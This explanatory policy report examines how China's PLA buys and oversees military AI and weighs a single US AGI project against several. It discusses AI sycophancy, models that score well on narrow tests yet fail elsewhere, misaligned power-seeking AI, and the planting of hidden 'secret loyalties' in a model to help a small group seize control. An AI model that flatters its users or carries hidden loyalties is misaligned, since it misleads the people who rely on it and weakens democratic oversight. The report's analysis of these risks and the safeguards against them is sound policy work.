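| Nontraditional vendors | 243 | 764 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |

Nontraditional vendors won almost half of these contracts but only about a quarter of the disclosed money, while state-owned enterprises won nearly two thirds of it. The largest winner among the state-owned enterprises, China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, won 90 contracts. Only one nontraditional vendor, the speech-recognition company iFlytek Digital, won as many as 20.

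Looking at all 1,560 winners, development seems even more scattered. The top 25 won 23% of the contracts, and roughly 1,200 organizations won just one each. The number of awards also rose by about 20% between the last eight months of 2023 and the same months of 2024. (The researchers give 16%, but their counts of 1,039 and 1,249 work out to 20%.)

Even the state-owned firms are less unified than they appear. China Electronics has dozens of semi-autonomous research institutes and hundreds of commercial subsidiaries, and its units that won contracts were spread across ten provinces and cities. The Chinese Academy of Sciences, the top research institution, had 44 affiliates among the bidders.

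Private firms may be closer to the state than they appear. Sichuan Tengden sold the PLA Rocket Force a combat drone, one of the first known cases of a company outside the state-owned sector supplying a complete weapon. But its founder had been deputy director of a state aircraft design institute, and two provincial-level governments invested in the company. McFaul and colleagues say that many of the nontraditional vendors in their study almost certainly have indirect or hidden ties to the state.

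Fusion therefore spreads development over many organizations while keeping political direction in one place. It may also have increased competition. All three types of supplier won a little over 60% of the contracts they were known to have bid on, so state firms had no obvious advantage in these notices. This comparison is weak because the notices list only the three most competitive bids. Competition for a contract also doesn't mean that a second team checks the product. A company that loses a bid to supply target-recognition software has no reason to examine the winner's software after the award, and probably no access to it.

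### One model under many systems

Many of these suppliers may be building on the same few models. McFaul and Bresnick write in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* that commercial laboratories, not the Chinese government, appear to develop the country's most capable models. The PLA then asks contractors to build those models into its own systems.

In March 2025, FDD's *China's Military Reportedly Deploys DeepSeek AI for Non-Combat Duties* cited a South China Morning Post report that the PLA was using DeepSeek in non-combat roles while exploring whether it could help in combat. Requests from the same year went further. McFaul and Bresnick found that a unit in Anhui Province wanted DeepSeek built into a cyber range, a training environment for hackers and defenders, with functions for "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". Another request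 was for a DeepSeek system to command a group of uncrewed vehicles. The think tank CNAS (2026) reported that PLA Unit 61716, which conducts psychological warfare against Taiwan, has worked with a Chinese firm on a system powered by DeepSeek.

DeepSeek's models were dominant in PLA tenders in 2025. Reuters reporters saw a dozen tenders that indicated their use and only one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen models, according to NDTV's *Robot Dogs, AI Drone Swarms* (2025). The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* counted dozens of procurement documents from a six-month period that called for tools based on DeepSeek's models.

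Fifty contractors could therefore deliver fifty tools with the same underlying fault. The May 2026 request named DeepSeek, Qwen, Moonshot AI's Kimi and models from MiniMax, which suggests that the PLA may be diversifying the models it uses, but models from different companies often make the same mistakes. A Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, published by AsiaOne as *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), found that military researchers had trained domestic systems on the outputs of OpenAI and Anthropic models. Systems trained this way could also copy the American models' errors.

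Open weights also reduce a developer's control over its model. Anthropic could refuse to drop its limits on military use because the Pentagon depended on the company's agreement. DeepSeek cannot take back its weights once a PLA contractor has downloaded them. This protects the PLA from losing a supplier, but it also means that a developer that finds a dangerous flaw can't repair the PLA's copy and may never learn how the model fails on a closed military network.

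Some developers may be more closely involved with the military. In November 2026, the House select committee on China and the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a report on Chinese AI models, with an annex on Zhipu and the PLA's Cyberspace Force. According to IANS, people associated with one of the force's intelligence units had visited Zhipu's headquarters several times, most recently in August. The committees had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between Zhipu and the force, but they did not say what the visitors discussed. The committees' Republican chairmen were also arguing for restrictions on Chinese models, so they had a reason to interpret the evidence in the most worrying way.

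### The Central Military Commission and the Party

The Central Military Commission heads the PLA and is formally two bodies, one of the Party and one of the state, with the same members. It has its own departments for operations, weapons purchasing, political work, discipline and auditing. Xi personally holds final authority over the military under what the Party calls the Chairman Responsibility System.

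The Party is also present inside each unit. In larger units, a commander shares authority with a political commissar, an officer responsible for loyalty, personnel and morale. A Party committee makes the main decisions collectively. In principle, the commissar is a second reviewer for every AI system, and could question a new targeting tool's repeated failures in exercises or delay its use. But commissars are not testing engineers, and no public evidence indicates that they assess AI reliability. They also belong to the same hierarchy as the commander.

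China has reorganized the parts of the PLA most involved with AI almost as often as the Pentagon has reorganized its central AI office. At the end of 2015, Xi combined space, cyber, electronic and psychological warfare in a new Strategic Support Force. On April 19, 2024, he replaced it with three branches that report directly to the Central Military Commission. The Aerospace Force runs military space operations, the Cyberspace Force runs cyber operations, and the Information Support Force builds and defends the networks that connect the rest of the military.

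A common technical standard is most likely to develop in the Information Support Force, because most military AI will need its networks and data. There is no public evidence that the force can stop another service from using an unsafe model.

The reorganization also gave the Central Military Commission more to supervise. It now directly oversees at least 28 organizations: four services, four supporting branches, five regional theater commands and 15 departments and other offices of its own. The commission's membership recently fell from seven to two.

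### Civilian AI rules do not reach the PLA

China has binding rules for civilian generative AI. Interim measures that took effect in August 2023 make companies responsible for the content their models produce and require those with influential public services to undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. The measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They exempt organizations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public, so a unit running DeepSeek on a closed network appears to fall outside them.

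Other laws make the separation more explicit. The Cybersecurity Law leaves the protection of military networks to the Central Military Commission, and the Data Security Law does the same for military data. The Party has therefore integrated the civilian and military supply of technology much more thoroughly than the rules that govern it.

The civilian rules may still affect the military indirectly. Developers train public models to avoid content that the Party forbids, and a PLA contractor may download a model that still avoids it. An analyst who asked the model about unrest in a Chinese city might get an evasive answer. Passing a civilian security assessment would also be very weak evidence of whether a model could distinguish a warship from a ferry.

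The PLA's general regulations on testing military equipment, signed by Xi, took effect in February 2022. They cover performance tests, operational trials and checks after equipment enters service. It is unclear how they apply to a small software project with a three-month deadline.

China appears to have published no counterpart to the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons. It has stated its public positions mostly through diplomacy. In a 2022 paper for United Nations talks, China listed five traits of unacceptable autonomous weapons. One is that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started, so a weapon with a working off switch would apparently not meet the description. In November 2024, Presidents Xi and Biden agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

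### What PLA writers say about reliability

Chinese military writers discuss AI's faults quite openly, as long as the faults are technical. *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, a War on the Rocks essay by Jaehwan Lim (2026), a political scientist at Aoyama Gakuin University, provides the best evidence. Lim searched more than 145,000 articles published between January 2018 and June 2026 in the PLA Daily, the Central Military Commission's newspaper.

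About 340 of the articles linked AI to training data, data quality or similar subjects. Nine appeared in 2018, 77 in 2025 and 71 in the first half of 2026. Some writers raised concerns that American testers share. Some warned that skewed training data could make a model direct fire at less important targets. Others described a "high score, low ability" trap, in which a model does well in a narrow evaluation and badly elsewhere.

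In June 2026 the newspaper also warned about sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to tell users what they want to hear. Liu reported in *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield* that the newspaper called for action to keep this from harming PLA operations. Sycophancy could be especially dangerous in a headquarters where junior officers already hesitate to contradict a general.

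PLA Daily writers consistently leave the final decision to a human commander. The number of articles that said so explicitly rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Lim found these articles by searching for phrases, so the figures measure how often the newspaper makes the claim, not whether units follow it. Because the Central Military Commission authorizes everything the newspaper prints, the articles do establish an official position.

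The PLA has also bought some testing work. Beijing Jiao Tong University won a contract for a tool to analyze uncertainty in deep reinforcement learning and an environment for verifying the results. Tsinghua University won one for software that generates artificial targets for drones, which could help testers learn what fools a targeting system. The contracts suggest someone in the PLA takes reliability seriously.

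Another contract went to Rainbow UAV Technology, which makes the Rainbow series of military drones, to develop measures for verifying the performance of sensing equipment carried on the Rainbow-4. Involving the manufacturer makes sense because it knows the aircraft best. But without independent review of the measures, the company could help set the standard for its own product. The award notice does not indicate whether a separate PLA team would run the tests.

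### How the purges affect oversight

On January 24, 2026, China's defense ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, the senior vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, who ran its Joint Staff Department. China formally removed both from the state commission on August 28, according to AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026). Only Xi Jinping and Zhang Shengmin remained active members. Zhang Shengmin spent his career in discipline inspection and has never commanded troops in the field.

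Lim wrote that Xi could refill the commission at a single meeting of the Party's Central Committee. The committee met for four days in late October. It promoted Zhang Shengmin to the Politburo, but he was still the commission's only member besides Xi, according to ABC News' *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026).

The purges extend well beyond the commission. CSIS's *The Purges Within China's Military Are Even Deeper Than You Think* draws on a database of more than 100 senior officers whom Xi has purged or may have purged since 2022. Lim cites an estimate that barely a fifth of the PLA's key leadership posts have permanent occupants and nearly half have interim ones. An acting commander who wants to keep the job may be reluctant to reject a system that Xi's priorities favor.

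Some investigations have targeted people who buy and build military technology. Li Shangfu ran the weapons purchasing department from 2017 to 2022, then became defense minister. The Party expelled him in 2024 for corruption. Asia Society's *PLA Watch #2* (2025) lists investigations of senior officials at several state arms makers, including Norinco and China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation. McFaul and colleagues found that both companies were among the leading winners of AI contracts.

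Purges can serve as oversight, because a company that bribes an officer to accept bad software creates a safety problem that a corruption inspector may be the first to find. In January 2024 Bloomberg reported American intelligence assessments that corruption had left China with missiles filled with water instead of fuel and silo lids that didn't work properly. Outside analysts doubted parts of that account, but if it was roughly right, the inspections exposed dangerous defects that the military's ordinary reporting had missed.

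But the investigations exposed the defects late, and fear of being investigated can make officers hide new ones. The Central Military Commission seems to know this, since its new disciplinary rules, which Lim quotes, barred units in late 2025 from faking readiness for war or training results.

Lim mainly argues that such falsehoods can get into AI. For example, a commander could exaggerate a brigade's readiness because several superiors have disappeared, and a decision-support system that takes in the report could recommend sending the brigade into a battle it can't win. Systems that rely mostly on sensors, such as a model that looks for submarines in sonar recordings, are much less exposed to false reports. Probasco and colleagues found that the PLA requests decision-support systems partly because its leaders distrust their officers' judgment, so bad reporting may do the most damage to tools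 the leadership especially wants.

Well over a hundred PLA Daily articles discussed both AI and the honesty of data, but Lim found none that connected bad military data to officers' fear of punishment. The editors may have missed the connection, or they may have considered it unprintable because it would implicate Xi's campaign. Either way, officers cannot debate the problem in the PLA's main newspaper, though they may do so in classified reports.

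### China and the United States compared

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Who builds | Military services, defense and intelligence agencies, and their contractors | State arms makers, research institutes, universities and hundreds of private firms |
| Who sets rules | Congress, the White House, the Secretary of Defense and each agency | The Central Military Commission under Xi; its rules for AI are mostly not public |
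| Who tests | Program offices and service test organizations, with a central office overseeing some operational tests | Apparently PLA units, military test organizations and suppliers |
| Who outside the chain of command can look | Congress, its auditors at GAO, the courts and the press | No independent body that publishes findings; Party inspectors report to the same leadership |

The two countries are most alike in who builds AI systems and differ most in who can scrutinize that work from outside, so fragmentation alone doesn't explain much of the difference in oversight.

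Some analysts would see the second row as an advantage for China. If Xi decided that every targeting system needed a working off switch, he could order it for the entire PLA without waiting for a legislature or negotiating with the services. US officials were still writing documents in 2026 to define who is responsible for what. Xi can also compel a company to cooperate, and he dissolved the Strategic Support Force and set up its successors in a day. This authority could matter a great deal for a risk that demands a fast and uniform response, such as a flaw in a model that hundreds of units use.

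An order still has to pass down the chain of command to the unit. The warning about fabricated training results suggests that PLA units sometimes fake results to satisfy headquarters. Units could respond to a common test standard in the same way, reporting hundreds of successful tests while running few. There is also no public evidence that Xi has used his authority to impose a safety standard for AI, although he may have done so in secret.

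The argument against unified authority is that reports of problems can get lost on their way up the chain of command. If a report of a dangerous fault has to pass through five levels, and each officer has an 80% chance of sending it on, it reaches the top about 33% of the time. Adding an outside auditor who has a 50% chance of finding the same fault and reporting it directly raises the chance that the leadership hears about it to about 66%. These probabilities are invented, and the calculation assumes that the auditor works independently of the chain of command. An auditor helps most where officers are most afraid to report, but a leader like Xi is least likely to allow one there.

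Outside bodies don't guarantee safety. The dissents on Iraq's weapons did not prevent the war, and Hegseth made cuts to the Pentagon's testing office with one memorandum. Xi also has strong reasons to want weapons that work, and he may get accurate private reports from auditors or inspectors.

The second argument has better support. The Central Military Commission's own regulations describe false reporting, while the benefits of a uniform Chinese safety standard are still hypothetical. However, the evidence of false reporting comes from training and readiness, and nobody outside China has shown that false reporting has corrupted a particular AI system.

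### How little outsiders can verify

Nearly everything known about the PLA's AI comes from procurement records, patents and papers. These documents show what units wanted to buy or what engineers proposed. After reviewing hundreds of them in 2025, Reuters could not establish whether contractors had built all the products, according to The Jerusalem Post. How widely China has deployed such systems is a state secret.

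The contract data cover a small and unusual part of PLA spending. The 2,090 award notices that gave a price totaled $535.5 million over two years, or about 0.1% of China's military spending. The data exclude classified purchases, which presumably include the most dangerous systems. Other researchers would also struggle to check CSET's work, because the requests that Probasco and colleagues studied are no longer online. The researchers didn't cite individual documents because the documents are sensitive, but they invite readers to contact them about sources.

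The amount of public information may be shrinking. Rules that took effect on March 1, 2025, restrict what people in China can publish online about the military, according to Asia Society's *PLA Watch #1* (2025). Some procurement notices are still available, and the House committees cited several from 2026. The PLA probably publishes them because it can't attract new civilian suppliers without telling them what it wants to buy, but it has no similar reason to publish test results.

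There appears to be no public Chinese report of a military AI system failing a test. That could mean the systems are good, the PLA tests them badly, or it keeps the failures secret. The staff shortage at the Pentagon's Responsible AI division is public knowledge, but outsiders don't know whether the PLA has an equivalent office.

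## The case for and against a single national project

China spreads military AI development across hundreds of suppliers but centralizes political direction. Some Americans want to centralize development as well, by putting their country's most advanced AI work into one government-led project. They are mostly thinking of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at all mental work.

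### Who has proposed it

The best-known proposal came from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. Its 2024 annual report recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) recounts that Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025.

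A government could create a single project without buying any company. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes a route through the Defense Production Act, which lets the president control the distribution of essential materials and facilities and compel companies to accept defense contracts. A president who steered enough computing power to one project would leave other companies unable to train a leading model. Whether this is feasible without approval from Congress or the courts is contested.

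Other proposals are about ownership. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, argued that a technology as dangerous as AI should not be left to "oligarchs". Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*, reported that in June 2026 both President Trump and Senator Bernie Sanders were open to partial government ownership. But if the government held shares in OpenAI and Anthropic, the two laboratories would still compete with each other.

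Adam Thierer opposes all of these forms of government control in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026). He thinks people regularly call for such control during technological revolutions, with safety and security among their usual reasons.

### The Genesis Mission

The federal government took a partial step toward a single national project with the Genesis Mission, which Trump created by executive order on November 24, 2025. The order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), compares the effort to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. McKenzie (2025) reported that administration officials also compared its scale to that of the Apollo program. The Department of Energy (2025), which runs the mission, aims to double the productivity and impact of American research within ten years.

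The mission's main product is a shared computing platform. The Energy Secretary brings together the national laboratories' supercomputers, secure cloud services and federal scientific datasets. Researchers use these to train models for particular sciences and to build AI agents that can test hypotheses and automate experiments. The secretary had to list at least 20 scientific challenges, in fields such as biotechnology, fusion and semiconductors. The Energy Department then had until August 21, 2026, to try to show the platform working on at least one of them.

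This is far from a single project. The models are for specific scientific fields, and the order neither stops companies from developing their own general models nor requires them to hand those over. Other agencies keep their legal authority, and the president's science adviser convenes and guides them but cannot merge their programs. The mission also depends on money from Congress. The consolidation is inside the Energy Department, where the secretary must put all the resources the mission uses on one platform.

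The order sets detailed requirements for cybersecurity and user vetting, but none for testing whether a model behaves safely. The secretary's annual report to the president must cover the platform's capabilities, research results and partnerships, but need not cover accidents or safety tests. This gap would be minor if the platform served only science, but in NSPM-11 the White House told the Energy Department to use the mission to develop AI for national security too. That memorandum also includes a general duty to test, which may close some of the gap if agencies apply it to models from the platform.

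### Racing

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson wrote the most detailed analysis of whether to centralize, *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), for Forethought, a research organization that studies the arrival of advanced AI. They define centralizing as either merging all Western AGI projects, which they assume are American in practice, or shutting down all but the leader. The essay, which they call a rough research note, examines how centralizing would affect racing, the concentration of power, and security against theft.

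One argument for a single project is that it would have no Western rival to beat, and so less reason to neglect safety. But teams inside the project might still race each other, and a government could instead restrain several projects through regulation. Competing projects also have reasons to examine each other's systems, publish safety research and sell safer products to customers who can tell the difference. Hadshar and Davidson are fairly confident that a single project would reduce racing between Western projects, but think the reduction might be small.

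They are much less sure how a single project would affect the race with China. Pooling American computing power could speed up development and lengthen the American lead, giving the United States more time to slow down later, when the systems become dangerous. Suppose the lead is 12 months and pooling adds six. The project could then pause for a year and still be ahead. But if China responds by merging its own programs and gains ten months, the lead shrinks to eight months, and a year's pause would put the United States behind.

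A merged American project might also be slower than expected because of bureaucracy and lost innovation, or because China tried to obstruct it, for example by blockading Taiwan. And if the government had justified the merger as a way to beat China, its leaders could find it politically hard to pause even with a comfortable lead. Hadshar and Davidson conclude that centralizing could make the race with China either more or less intense.

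### Concentration of power

Hadshar and Davidson worry most about the power a single project would have. It would control more resources than any one of several competing projects. It also would not need to sell its best models to keep up with competitors, so the public and other countries would probably get worse AI. The project would work more closely with the government too, since a president could give one project more attention than each of five.

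In the worst case, a small group uses the project to seize control of the country. The group could do this by giving the AI secret loyalties, which are hidden biases toward the interests of its developers or another small group. An official might ask such a system for advice on a disputed election and get an answer that subtly favors the group. Rival developers have the expertise to find such a bias and a motive to expose it, but a single project would have no rivals.

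Good design could reduce these dangers. The government could publish the project's risk assessments, bar the project from lobbying or investing in the media, and let many companies adapt and sell its models. But Hadshar and Davidson point out that such limits would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival", so a later government could drop them. They had not seen a plan that came close to being robust enough.

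Power might become concentrated even without a merger. A company that got far enough ahead could be in the same position as a national project, and Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes a scenario in which the first project to build AGI determines what happens to the world next. Gibbons compares today's company heads, who can each decide to release a dangerous model, to an American president, who alone can order a nuclear launch. With five such people, a reckless release is more likely, but none of them controls all of the technology.

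Competition can even help someone install secret loyalties. In a footnote to the forum version of *Should there be just one western AGI project*, Hadshar and Davidson note that a chief executive in a fierce race could more easily justify skipping internal checks. Still, they are confident that a single project would concentrate power further, by a little or a lot depending on its design.

### Security against theft

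A trained model is stored as a set of numbers called weights, and anyone who copies them can run the model. A single project would have fewer security systems that could fail, more money to protect the weights, and probably the government's best defenses.

A single project would also be a more attractive target. China might attack it earlier and harder, before its defenses were finished. Some weak points depend on the number of employees and buildings, so one very large project might have as many as several small projects. The government could also protect several projects, or set strict security standards and leave the companies to pay for them. Hadshar and Davidson think that a single project's model weights would be harder to steal but that thieves would try harder, and they don't know which effect is larger. They guess that centralizing would do more to stop weaker thieves than China.

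With multiple projects, each needs much better security than a single project would to give the same overall protection. If a single project has a 20% chance of losing its model, three independent projects with equally dangerous models would each have to reduce their chance to about 7% to keep the combined risk at 20%.

The Manhattan Project is not an encouraging precedent, because Soviet spies infiltrated it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one, the philosopher Toby Ord concludes that even with security like that at Los Alamos, key ideas would leak and rivals would stay close behind. In another, Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe argue that secrecy can badly damage an organization's ability to deliberate. If they are right, a project that excluded outsiders to prevent theft could also lose people who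 might have spotted its mistakes.

### A tentative case against

Hadshar and Davidson's main conclusion is that nobody should be sure whether centralizing AI development would be good, and they caution readers who are "very confident that centralizing would be good." Their best guess is that it would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. They also think that how well a project is run matters more than the number of projects.

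This guess depends on how they compare two dangers. They put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend) below 10%, and acknowledge that many people put it higher. A reader who puts it at 50% could accept almost everything in the essay and still favor a single project, if it would be more careful. They also say they could be wrong in other ways. For example, regulation might fail to slow the companies, or China might lack the chips to respond.

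They also reject the argument that one project is inevitable and that people should therefore focus on designing it well. Rising training costs favor fewer projects, but if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, the market has room for at least two. A government worried about national security can also use contracts and partnerships, as the Pentagon already does.

### Each project as another chance to fail

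The strongest reply came from a commenter on the forum version of the essay, who compared building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn. Some balls are aligned systems and some are misaligned. Each additional project means more draws, which makes a misaligned system more likely even if no project races or cuts corners. The commenter also argued that destroying humanity is easier than protecting it, so an aligned system would not cancel out the harm from a misaligned one.

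Davidson replied that one good project could make the others safer. It might find a working alignment method and share it, or produce convincing evidence that ordinary training leads AI to seek power. It could also show that safe development is commercially viable, which would leave other companies no excuse for developing AI unsafely. Davidson would rather have five projects, two of which have solved alignment, than one project with a two-in-five chance of solving it.

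They disagree mostly about what happens when good and bad systems coexist. The table shows the chance of a good outcome under two opposite assumptions, if projects succeed or fail independently of one another.

| Chance that each project builds an aligned system | One project | Five projects, if one aligned system protects everyone | Five projects, if one misaligned system ruins everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
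| 40% | 40% | 92% | 1% |
| 95% | 95% | Almost 100% | 77% |

Real projects hire from the same group of researchers and use similar training methods, so they would tend to succeed or fail together, which makes the number of projects less important. If all five always had the same result, both five-project columns would match the one-project column.

The commenter doubted that companies would share a valuable alignment method with competitors, and thought that fewer than 500 people could verify one. Davidson answered that others could rely on the judgment of a regulator or a government safety institute. Overall, Davidson thought that for the next few years one good project would help far more than one bad project would hurt, but that this could reverse once AI can design weapons capable of ending the world.

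That position seems reasonable, but it supports having multiple projects only temporarily. AI has also become much more capable since the essay appeared in December 2024. Someone who accepts Davidson's view should want a way to limit the number of dangerous training runs later, even while opposing a merger now.

### Seven safety features

Hastings-Woodhouse examines how to make a government AGI project less dangerous, without taking a position on whether to centralize. The paper's seven recommendations draw on semi-structured interviews with experts in AI safety and governance. It does not give the number of interviewees, so the recommendations are better read as informed proposals than as a measure of expert agreement.

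| Feature | How it would work | Who it needs outside the project |
|---|---|---|
| Information escalation | Staff report dangerous capabilities to leaders and can file formal dissents | Congress, to strengthen whistleblower protection |
| Pause protocols | Any technical worker can trigger a short halt to training, and longer pauses need more senior approval | The board, which has the final decision, and the president, who can also order a halt |
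| Board oversight | Civilian experts approve or reject large training runs and certain uses of new models | Congress, to give the board legal power |
| Audit and risk monitoring | One team looks for failures in risk management, and another estimates the chance of catastrophe | Possibly a special inspector general, as well as GAO |
| Geopolitics division | Analysts track rivals and plan for crises such as theft or an attempted coup | A separate body, perhaps an office in the Pentagon |
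| Verification project | Engineers develop ways to check compliance with a treaty limiting AI | A national laboratory, chipmakers and foreign partners |
| Automated research plan | Staff limit how far AI can speed up its own development | The board, which approves the plan |

Much of this depends on the board. Before a model moves from one stage to the next, its developers would have to give the board a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the next step is safe. Approval would require more than a simple majority. Hastings-Woodhouse wants Congress to make these decisions binding. The paper bases the board partly on the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. Presidents appoint that board's five members with the Senate's consent, and no more than three can belong to one party. But it is weaker than the proposed board, because the Energy Department must respond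 to its recommendations but doesn't have to accept them.

The geopolitics division would be separate because developers who want to move faster might exaggerate China's progress. Some Manhattan Project scientists later concluded that false beliefs about German and Soviet progress had made them less cautious. An intelligence office that did not build AI would have less reason to exaggerate a rival's progress.

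The project could introduce some of the features without a new law, such as an emergency message system modeled on the one that alerts the president to urgent intelligence. That system cut delivery times from nine and a half hours to under one hour in its first year. But fast messages would help little if the people who receive them don't want to stop.

The plan's greatest difficulty is that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models far more advanced than today's. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that a project following these rules would probably have to pause, perhaps for a long time. A single project could at least use one set of limits without the risk that a less careful American company would overtake it. But the commission that called for a new Manhattan Project wanted it to race, and a government that sets up a project to race may be the least willing to give a board the power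 to stop it.

### What carries over to agencies

These arguments mostly concern separately owned companies that train their own models. American military and intelligence agencies already answer to the same president, are subject to most of the same laws, and increasingly buy from the same few suppliers. Merging their AI programs would therefore have different effects from merging the companies.

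The argument about theft still holds, because every agency that keeps a copy of a model has to protect it, and a thief needs only the worst-protected copy. The joint model exchanges ordered in NSPM-11 could add copies. But if a company supplied the model, it also has the weights, and merging the agencies would not protect that copy. The White House has chosen instead to strengthen the defenses of separate organizations. The memorandum called for baseline AI security practices across the national security agencies. It also ordered partnerships that could help companies vet staff, secure data centers and rehearse attacks.

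The argument about racing is weaker for agencies of one government, because their common superior could stop a race between them without merging them. Their competition also has little effect on the lead over China in AGI, since companies do most of the advanced training.

A merger's effect on the concentration of power is harder to judge. Formally it would change little, because the president already commands all the agencies. But each agency has its own lawyers, experts and congressional committees, and any of them might question an improper order. If one office ran every AI system used for surveillance, a president would need the cooperation of far fewer people to misuse them. Separate agencies are still a safeguard, though a weaker one than separate companies, which can refuse a contract, as Anthropic did. Hadshar and Davidson's worry about public access to AI hardly applies, since these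 agencies don't sell AI to the public.

The urn argument applies to only some of the risks. Ten agencies using the same commercial model share one draw for its original training. But each agency may adapt the model, connect it to different tools and give its agents different permissions, and each of these choices is another chance to make a dangerous mistake. Merging the agencies' programs would reduce the number of separate setups, though not necessarily the number of agents running.

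Merging companies removes the rivals best able to expose a bad model, but merging the agencies' purchasing could improve outside scrutiny by giving the government more power to demand training data and test results that vendors now withhold. Vendors may give a small agency nothing, while they would find it much harder to refuse a buyer that represents the whole military. The government could also use this bargaining power to make vendors drop their restrictions on dangerous uses, so the benefit depends on what the buyer wants.

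Antitrust law discourages companies from merging, but government officials often tell agencies to consolidate to save money. The Genesis order, for example, directs agencies to align their AI programs while "avoiding duplication of effort". An agency that wants to keep a separate system as a check on another may have to justify the expense.

### One body trains and many adapt

Hadshar and Davidson suggest a compromise in which a central project is limited to training and safety-testing the most advanced models. It would have to share models close to its best with several private companies, which would adapt and sell them. The project would have little power to use its own technology, and the public would still have a choice of suppliers.

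A national laboratory could train a general model, test it for dangerous abilities and give agencies access to it. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency might adapt it to analyze satellite images, and Cyber Command might adapt it to defend networks. Each agency would test its own version and report any faults to the laboratory, which could correct the general model for everyone. This would concentrate scarce experts on the hardest tests while leaving decisions about each mission to the people who know it.

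A flaw that the laboratory missed would reach every agency, which is a common-cause failure. Adapting a model can also weaken its safeguards, so the laboratory's tests wouldn't be enough for the version that troops use. If agencies need local copies for their classified networks, some of the security advantage disappears. Agencies could avoid local copies by using the model remotely, but a unit in combat can't count on a connection.

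The present system already somewhat resembles a single national project, since a few companies train models that many agencies adapt. Moving the training into a government laboratory would let officials see data and methods that companies keep secret. But the laboratory could not easily refuse a government order, and agencies could no longer switch to a competitor if the laboratory's model was bad.

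### Many builders under one inspector

Hadshar and Davidson also suggest keeping several projects but requiring each to get approval from a central body before training a significantly more capable model. One commenter thought rules this strict amounted to centralization. Davidson disagreed because several organizations would still do the training and none would have sole control of the technology, so oversight would be centralized but development would not.

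The inspector could approve agencies' deployments as well as their training. Suppose the Air Force wants to use an AI agent that reroutes supply flights. It would register the agent, disclose the agent's base model and submit its test results. The inspector could repeat some of the tests, ask the Army whether it had found faults in a similar system, and refuse approval until the Air Force fixed any problems. Low-risk tools, such as a program that summarizes meetings, might need only registration.

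The Pentagon's senior review of autonomous weapons already gives individual officials this kind of veto, but they all work for the Secretary of Defense. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission is a better model for independence. Its five Senate-confirmed members set binding safety rules. An AI inspector would need similar binding authority, an inspector general's access to agency records, and a budget and minimum staff set by Congress.

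A single inspector could still fail. If its tests missed a certain kind of fault, they would miss it in every agency. Its leaders might adopt the agencies' priorities, or stop telling outsiders much about their work, as the Pentagon's central AI office has begun to do. GAO could repeat a sample of the inspector's reviews, and Congress could require the inspector to publish how many systems it approved, rejected and exempted. Slow reviews would be a separate problem, since agencies with urgent missions would press for waivers.

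An inspector would do less than a single project to protect model weights from theft, because several builders would still hold them. But an inspector could also do less damage if the wrong people took it over. They could approve unsafe systems or block good ones, but they would not control a powerful model that nobody else had.
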